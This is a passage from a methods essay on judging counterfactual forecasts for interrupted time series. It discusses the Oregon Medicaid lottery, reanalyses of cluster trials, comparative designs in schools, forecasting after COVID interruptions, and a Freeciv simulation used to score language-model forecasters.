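A second application uses a less predictable series, gender-based crimes registered by police in the Indian state of Haryana, which opened 20 police stations staffed by women in August 2015. Over the next two months, existing stations registered 0.049 fewer of these crimes a day per 100,000 people than forecast (95 percent interval 0.023 to 0.076), while the total across all stations showed no significant change. This fits the explanation that existing stations redirected women to the new ones. In one-day-ahead backtests, Cho's 95 percent intervals covered 90 percent of outcomes, compared with 35 to 38 percent for segmented regressions, so even intervals that allow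 for many curves can be slightly too narrow on real data.

### Who chooses the bound?

Critics can object that the allowance is as untestable as the exact assumption it replaces. Even if an allowance covers every bend in the earlier data, it may be too small for the period after the break. In the example, an analyst who wants to report a positive effect can also stop at M̄ = 1.5 and leave out M̄ = 2.

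Analysts also choose whether to measure the series in levels or logarithms. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that if trends are parallel in levels, they generally are not parallel in logarithms. A series that grows by 5 percent a year is a straight line in logarithms but curves upwards in levels, so a smoothness allowance of zero gives a different forecast on each scale.

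Defenders reply that readers can see the allowance and argue about it. Rambachan and Roth recommend reporting results for several allowances, so a reader who rejects M̄ = 1 can look up the range for M̄ = 2. Cho says that anyone claiming an effect should argue that the plausible curves are few enough for the interval to exclude zero. An exact assumption is also a choice, but readers can't see from it how much a small departure would matter.

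This reply works better when the analyst also reports the allowance in the units of the outcome. If the largest past deviation in the example had been 0.2 points instead of 2, the breakdown value would be 16.7 instead of 1.67, and the result would seem much safer. In both cases, a drift of 3.33 points a year for three years would remove the effect. Someone who knows the bus system can judge whether petrol prices or a new suburb could have caused that much drift, but would find a multiple of the past maximum harder to judge.

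The same calculation could help in the dispute over whether mortality would have kept falling without the pandemic. Suppose a baseline assumes that deaths would have fallen by 1.5 percent a year, and deaths in the second year are 2 percent above it. If deaths would have fallen by only about 0.5 percent a year, there were no excess deaths in that second year. Demographers could then check how often mortality decline has slowed that much in other periods and countries.

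## Tests where the missing outcome is known: experiments, simulations and resumed series

The five views differ on whether success before a break predicts success after it. A single series cannot settle this because it never contains Y(0) after the break, but a randomised experiment can settle it for one case. If a lottery decides who receives a treatment, the losers differ from the winners only by chance, even in ways that nobody measured. The losers' later outcomes therefore show, within sampling error, what would have happened to the winners without the treatment.

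Researchers can then ignore the control group and forecast the treated group's outcomes from its own past, as an analyst without a control group would have to. Their estimate differs from the experimental one by the forecast error after the break, Y(0) − Ŷ(0), plus some noise from the experiment. This is called a within-study comparison. Robert LaLonde published the first influential one in 1986, using the job-training experiment that Cerqua later used.

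### The Oregon Medicaid lottery

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to let some uninsured adults apply for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, used visits to 12 emergency departments in the Portland area to check whether extending a trend would have given the right answer. The people on the list who lived nearby included 9,626 lottery winners and 15,020 who were not selected.

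From March 2008 to September 2009, people who lost the lottery averaged 1.022 emergency visits each. Winning raised this by 0.101 visits (standard error 0.029), or about 10 percent. Many winners never enrolled, so the effect on those who enrolled because they won was larger, at 0.408 visits. The comparison uses the 0.101 figure because the forecast also covers everyone the lottery selected.

Baicker and Svoronos then dropped the control group. They divided January 2007 to September 2009 into 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the state began notifying winners, and fitted a segmented regression with a straight line on each side of that date. They estimated that winners made 0.280 fewer visits each (standard error 0.087) than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. An evaluator without the control group would have reported a large, statistically significant fall in emergency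 visits when Medicaid had raised them.

The regression coefficients show how the error arose. At the first notification, visits per person were 0.000828 below the extended line, and the gap grew by 0.0003 in each later period. Over 41 periods, this adds up to:

41 × (−0.000828) + (0 + 1 + … + 40) × (−0.0003) = −0.034 − 0.246 = −0.280

Nearly nine-tenths of the estimate therefore comes from the line continuing to climb after visits stopped rising. According to the experiment, the forecast was about 0.38 visits per person too high, an error of more than a third.

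Baicker and Svoronos tried several refinements. One adjusted for influenza, another treated the weeks when people could join the waiting list as a separate segment, and another dated the break from each group's notification, since the state notified winners in eight rounds. They also simply compared average visits before and after the break.

| Method | Estimated effect (visits per person) | Standard error |
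|---|---|---|
| Lottery, with randomised controls | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Straight line extended | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| Adjusted for influenza | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| Sign-up weeks treated separately | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| Break dated from each group's notification | −0.228 | 0.056 |
| Simple before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | 0.012 |

Every estimate that extended a trend had the wrong sign, while the crude before-and-after comparison had the right one. Allowing the trend to curve made the estimate even worse. The four trend estimates use much the same earlier data, so their agreement on the sign is weak evidence that it is right.

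The likely cause is how people joined the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and Baicker and Svoronos think hospitals probably encouraged uninsured emergency patients to apply. People who had just needed treatment also had more reason to want insurance. Visits by list members were therefore unusually high in the five two-week periods before the first notification, which made the fitted line too steep. Visits would have fallen back even without Medicaid, so the stability assumption failed.

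This pattern is the reverse of Ashenfelter's dip, the temporary fall in earnings described earlier among people who join training programmes. In Oregon, the randomised controls had joined the same list for the same reasons. Their visits also rose and fell back, so comparing the groups cancelled out the temporary rise.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Treating the sign-up weeks separately halved the slope of the earlier trend and brought the estimate much closer to zero, as one would expect if those weeks had distorted the estimate. But visits had also been rising during 2007, and Baicker and Svoronos could not tell whether that was a general trend, a seasonal pattern or an earlier effect of the same selection.

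### Did the earlier data give a warning?

Baicker and Svoronos propose two checks that an evaluator could run without a control group. The first searches the series for the date when the line changes most. This gave 31 December 2007, just before sign-up opened, instead of the start of notification in March. The second tests for a break at many dates. It found 11 statistically significant breaks before notification, one at notification and six after. Baicker and Svoronos conclude that the series fluctuated too much for a credible extrapolation.

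Neither check is a backtest, because neither scores a forecast made from earlier data. The first also uses data from after the break. Baicker and Svoronos ran both checks on a series where they already knew extrapolation had failed, so the results don't show how often the checks would reject a series that can be extrapolated accurately. A test that finds 11 breaks in 31 periods might also reject many usable series.

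Their published coefficients give a rough idea of what a backtest would have shown. At the start of 2008, visits were about 0.0051 per person above the line fitted to 2007, which stood at about 0.0254. A backtest with a pretend break at New Year, two months before anyone heard about coverage, would clearly have failed, with outcomes roughly 20 percent above the forecast.

The backtest would have been a poor guide to the later error, though, because its forecast was too low and the real forecast was too high. An analyst who followed the first view and corrected for past bias would have raised the forecast and reported an even larger fall in visits. A backtest that stopped in 2007 might have shown no problem. No backtest could have matched the real forecast's horizon, because that forecast covered 41 periods and only 31 came before the break.

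Statewide figures suggest that emergency visits are hard to extrapolate even without a waiting list. Baicker and Svoronos fitted the same kind of model to annual visits per 1,000 people in Oregon, with a break in 2008. With data up to 2010, the yearly trend appeared to drop by 18.3 visits per 1,000 after the break. With three more years of data, the change was +0.7, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

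### Nine health interventions

Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a more encouraging result in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. They looked for trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. From 524 reports they identified 89 trials that might be usable, obtained data from 19 and found eight suitable. One of the eight had tested two interventions, so there were nine comparisons. For each, they used only the treated group's data and fitted one line to the period before the intervention and another to the period after. They then extended the first line and measured the effect as the gap between the two lines halfway through the follow-up.

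In eight of the nine comparisons, the 95 percent interval from this method overlapped the interval from the trial. The method succeeded most clearly with an alert that prompted doctors to add missing problems to patients' records. Entries jumped as soon as the alert went live, the control group showed no change, and the methods gave very similar estimates. Fretheim (2025) recalls in *Evaluating health system interventions* that, in a Norwegian trial that encouraged doctors to prescribe a recommended blood-pressure drug, the time series gave an effect of 12 percent and the trial 9 percent.

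The exception was a trial of short educational messages to English doctors about diabetes. The share of patients meeting a blood-sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. Extending the earlier trend made the messages look effective, but the same change, which Fretheim and colleagues could not explain, occurred among doctors who had received none. The series had 24 time points before the messages, which is long for these trials, but no backtest could have revealed a change that began on the same date as the intervention. Subtracting the control group's series made the estimate consistent with the trial's result.

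Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard of agreement. If two independent estimates have the same standard error s, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart, but a difference of 2.77s is statistically significant. One of the eight agreements involved hospital units for patients with chest pain. The time series estimate was a fall in admissions of 5.2 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.0), while the trial estimate was a rise of 1.5 points (interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 5.8). The Oregon estimate that treated the sign-up weeks separately would also have counted as an agreement, because its interval of −0.23 to 0.09 overlaps the experiment's interval of 0.04 to 0.16.

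In the chest pain trial, it isn't clear which analysis was wrong. Admissions were already moving in opposite directions in the two groups of hospitals before the units opened, and the trial analysis ignored those trends. When Fretheim and colleagues analysed the difference between the groups over time, they found a fall of 8.1 points. Groups of hospitals can easily differ by chance, so an experiment of this kind is a noisy benchmark.

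Only four of the trials, including the diabetes and chest pain trials, had at least six time points on each side of the intervention, which Fretheim and colleagues consider the minimum for reliable results. In those four, extrapolation clearly succeeded twice, failed once, and once gave an effect with the opposite sign to the trial's. Most of the other five comparisons were too imprecise to add much evidence.

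### Schools and patients, with comparison groups

Education researchers have usually tested the comparative interrupted time series, a design that belongs to the fourth view. It extends the treated schools' trend, then adjusts the forecast by how far a group of comparison schools departed from theirs. These tests therefore provide little evidence about forecasting one series alone, but they provide some evidence on whether a method that performs well before a break also performs well after it.

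St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg (2014), in *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision*, took a randomised education experiment and replaced its control schools with others that had six earlier measurements. The estimates were extremely close to the experimental ones, with or without matching the schools. Using more of the earlier measurements helped if the analysis modelled the difference in trends correctly. If it did not, they could increase the bias, as a longer window did in the simulation by Botosaru and colleagues.

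St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook (2016), in *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, repeated the exercise with three experiments. They found no bias where the earlier difference in trends was clear and easy to model. Where it was volatile, agreement with the experimental results was mixed, and matching schools on both earlier scores and demographics worked best. Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, report that the preferred estimates differed from the experimental results by 0.01 to 0.07 standard deviations in the two of these experiments with stable trends, and by much more in the third, whose trend changed direction more than once.

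Sims and colleagues added four English trials. They plotted the trends over the four years before each intervention, chose a model to suit their shape, and estimated the effect on mathematics scores one year ahead. The table gives effects in standard deviations of school average scores.

| Intervention | Earlier trends | Trial | Comparison schools | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant feedback through electronic devices | Parallel | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
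| Support for teachers to use research | Parallel | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Teachers observing each other's lessons | Curved, not parallel | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Pupils meeting new mathematics at home first | Curved, not parallel | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

This pattern is consistent with backtesting being informative, but four trials are few. If earlier trends were unrelated to the errors, the two trials with parallel trends would have the two smallest differences one time in six. Under the same assumption, the experiment with unstable trends would have the worst result of the three in the 2016 study one time in three. Both would happen by chance about one time in 18.

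Each difference is also uncertain, because the trials' own standard errors are 0.10 or more, so Sims and colleagues emphasize the average difference, 0.03. Giving more weight to the more precise comparisons produces an average of 0.11, with a standard error of at most about 0.10. Sims and colleagues also found that the model they chose from the earlier trends was not always the one that would have come closest to the trial result.

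Anglin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *The validity of causal claims with repeated measures designs*, found a similar pattern outside education. They used an experiment in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey that let Medicaid patients direct their own care, and estimated the effect on medical spending with four comparison groups. The average bias was below 0.01 standard deviations, and it was smaller when the comparison group's earlier trend was visibly parallel to the patients'. Models that extended the earlier trends were less precise and slightly more biased than models that adjusted only for earlier levels. Oregon's before-and-after comparison had also been more accurate than its trend line, by a much larger margin.

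*Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* is a meta-analysis of 12 studies with comparison groups, ten of them checked against randomised experiments. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. Only one study was off by more than 0.10, which suggests that the low average was not the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

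### What separates the successes from the failures

The most obvious difference is how people entered the data. In Oregon, they joined the waiting list partly because of recent emergency visits, the outcome under study. Baicker and Svoronos suggest avoiding extrapolation whenever a programme selects its participants this way. A comparison group would help only if its members had been through the same spike in visits. National death counts are much safer in this respect, because a country's population is not selected on recent mortality.

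The diabetes trial failed for an unrelated reason, a change that affected everyone on the date of the intervention. National series are fully exposed to this problem. It is also harder to guard against than the problem in Oregon, because the earlier diabetes data could not have contained a warning like the one visible in Oregon's earlier data.

The length of the forecast also matters. Sims and colleagues forecast only one year ahead, whereas the Oregon forecast covered a longer period than its training data. Hallberg, Williams and Swanlund (2020), in *Improving the Use of Aggregate Longitudinal Data on School Performance*, varied the horizon in three school experiments and found that agreement with the randomised results declined for later outcomes. They also found that curved trends could add substantial bias in short series, which is a reason for caution about the curved models of Sims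 and colleagues. Those models had only four earlier years to fit and produced the two largest differences in the table. The shape of the trends and the type of model changed together across the four trials, so we can't tell which was responsible for the large differences.

A sudden, large effect also seems to help. When an alert makes entries jump overnight, a slightly wrong slope hardly changes the estimate. The Oregon effect was only 10 percent and built up over a year and a half, long enough that a wrong slope could easily produce an error larger than the effect.

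These comparisons cover only interventions that could be randomised, which excludes events such as pandemics and Supreme Court rulings. Most also come from researchers who still had usable data and would share them. Sims and colleagues note the limited coverage of their own trials, in which every school had volunteered. The evidence that good performance on earlier data carries over is therefore strongest for modest programmes with comparison groups. It is much weaker for nationwide breaks with no comparison series, where analysts depend most on backtests.

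### Forecasts made after an interruption

Some breaks end, at least partly, as when travel resumed after the pandemic closures. If a series then returns to its old path, its later values are close to what they would have been without the interruption, so an analyst can compare an old forecast with them.

*Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2025) compares several ways of treating the disrupted period when forecasting during or after an interruption. It uses two datasets that COVID-19 interrupted, one of them on Australian tourism.

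| Treatment of the disturbed stretch | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Use a model that adapts quickly to recent data | It forgets earlier seasonal patterns and may chase noise |
| Add terms for the start and end of the interruption | It assumes that the old pattern returns, so intervals may be too narrow |
| Mark the values as missing | Intervals stay wide until enough new data arrive |
| Replace the values with estimates of what might have been | Intervals are too narrow if the model treats the estimates as real data |
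| Give the values less weight | Most forecasting software does not allow it |
| Average several of these methods | The average mixes forecasts with different aims |

The last drawback matters most here. The first two methods try to forecast what will happen, including the effects of the interruption. Marking the interrupted values as missing or replacing them gives a forecast of what might have happened in that period without the interruption. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar state that they are not trying to measure the interruption's impact, and they judge forecasts against what did happen. A method can do well on that test by learning the lasting effects of the break, which a counterfactual forecast must leave out. Krishna and colleagues' evaluation has the same problem, because they counted their LSTM's closeness to pandemic-era overdose deaths in its favour.

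A close match after an interruption is somewhat more informative. If a country's visitor numbers return to the forecast level once its borders reopen, the simplest explanation is that the old pattern survived and the forecast captured it, though a lasting effect and a forecast error could also have cancelled out. In either case, the match covers only the months after reopening, so the forecasts for the closure itself remain untested. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar add that estimates for the gap are not true forecasts if the model also used data from after it. Such estimates are interpolations, like those in the tests of Italian mortality that left out a year in the middle.

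Brief technical interruptions should make better tests than pandemics. If a passenger counter fails for a month, people keep taking the bus as before, so the counts after the repair are what they would have been without the failure. They are a fair test of a forecast made before the failure, but we can learn little from them about breaks that change behaviour.

### A simulated world with both outcomes

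In a simulation, researchers can run the same history twice. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Forecasters, mostly AI language models, read a report on the game at turn 60 and then answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. For some questions, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and play out both versions, so they can observe both Y(0) and Y(1).

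They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine language models, all older than the current generation, forecast the altered world with and without information about the change. This information improved every model's forecasts on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 points for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the questions could explain the models' response. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the question included an empty condition, and 0.360 when the condition was the real change of government. The model was evidently responding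 to the content of the condition, but its forecasts became much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the average gains. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations and not yet a full test.

The exercise tests whether a forecaster can predict the effect of a change it knows about. A counterfactual forecast instead starts from the world with the change and predicts the world without it. Forecasting the untouched games is closer to that task, and there the models' errors grew with the horizon. For questions about quantities, the average error score rose from 0.134 at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. At the last two horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile. Good results 30 turns ahead would have been a poor guide to results 200 turns ahead.

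Nobody has yet used these games to test whether models that pass a backtest also forecast the counterfactual well, though the games would suit that question. A researcher could backtest a model on turns 1 to 60, forecast the later turns, and score the forecast against the untouched copy, then repeat this over hundreds of games. Playing each copy many times with different random numbers, as Lee and colleagues propose for scoring probabilities, would separate the effect of a change from luck.

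The researcher would have to choose the timing of the change carefully. If the change always comes at turn 60, whatever the state of the game, nothing else tends to change with it, so the counterfactual forecast is as easy as any other forecast over the same turns. In practice, governments tend to act after a bad year, and people join waiting lists after a visit to hospital, so a harder and more realistic test would change a civilisation's government only after its treasury had collapsed.
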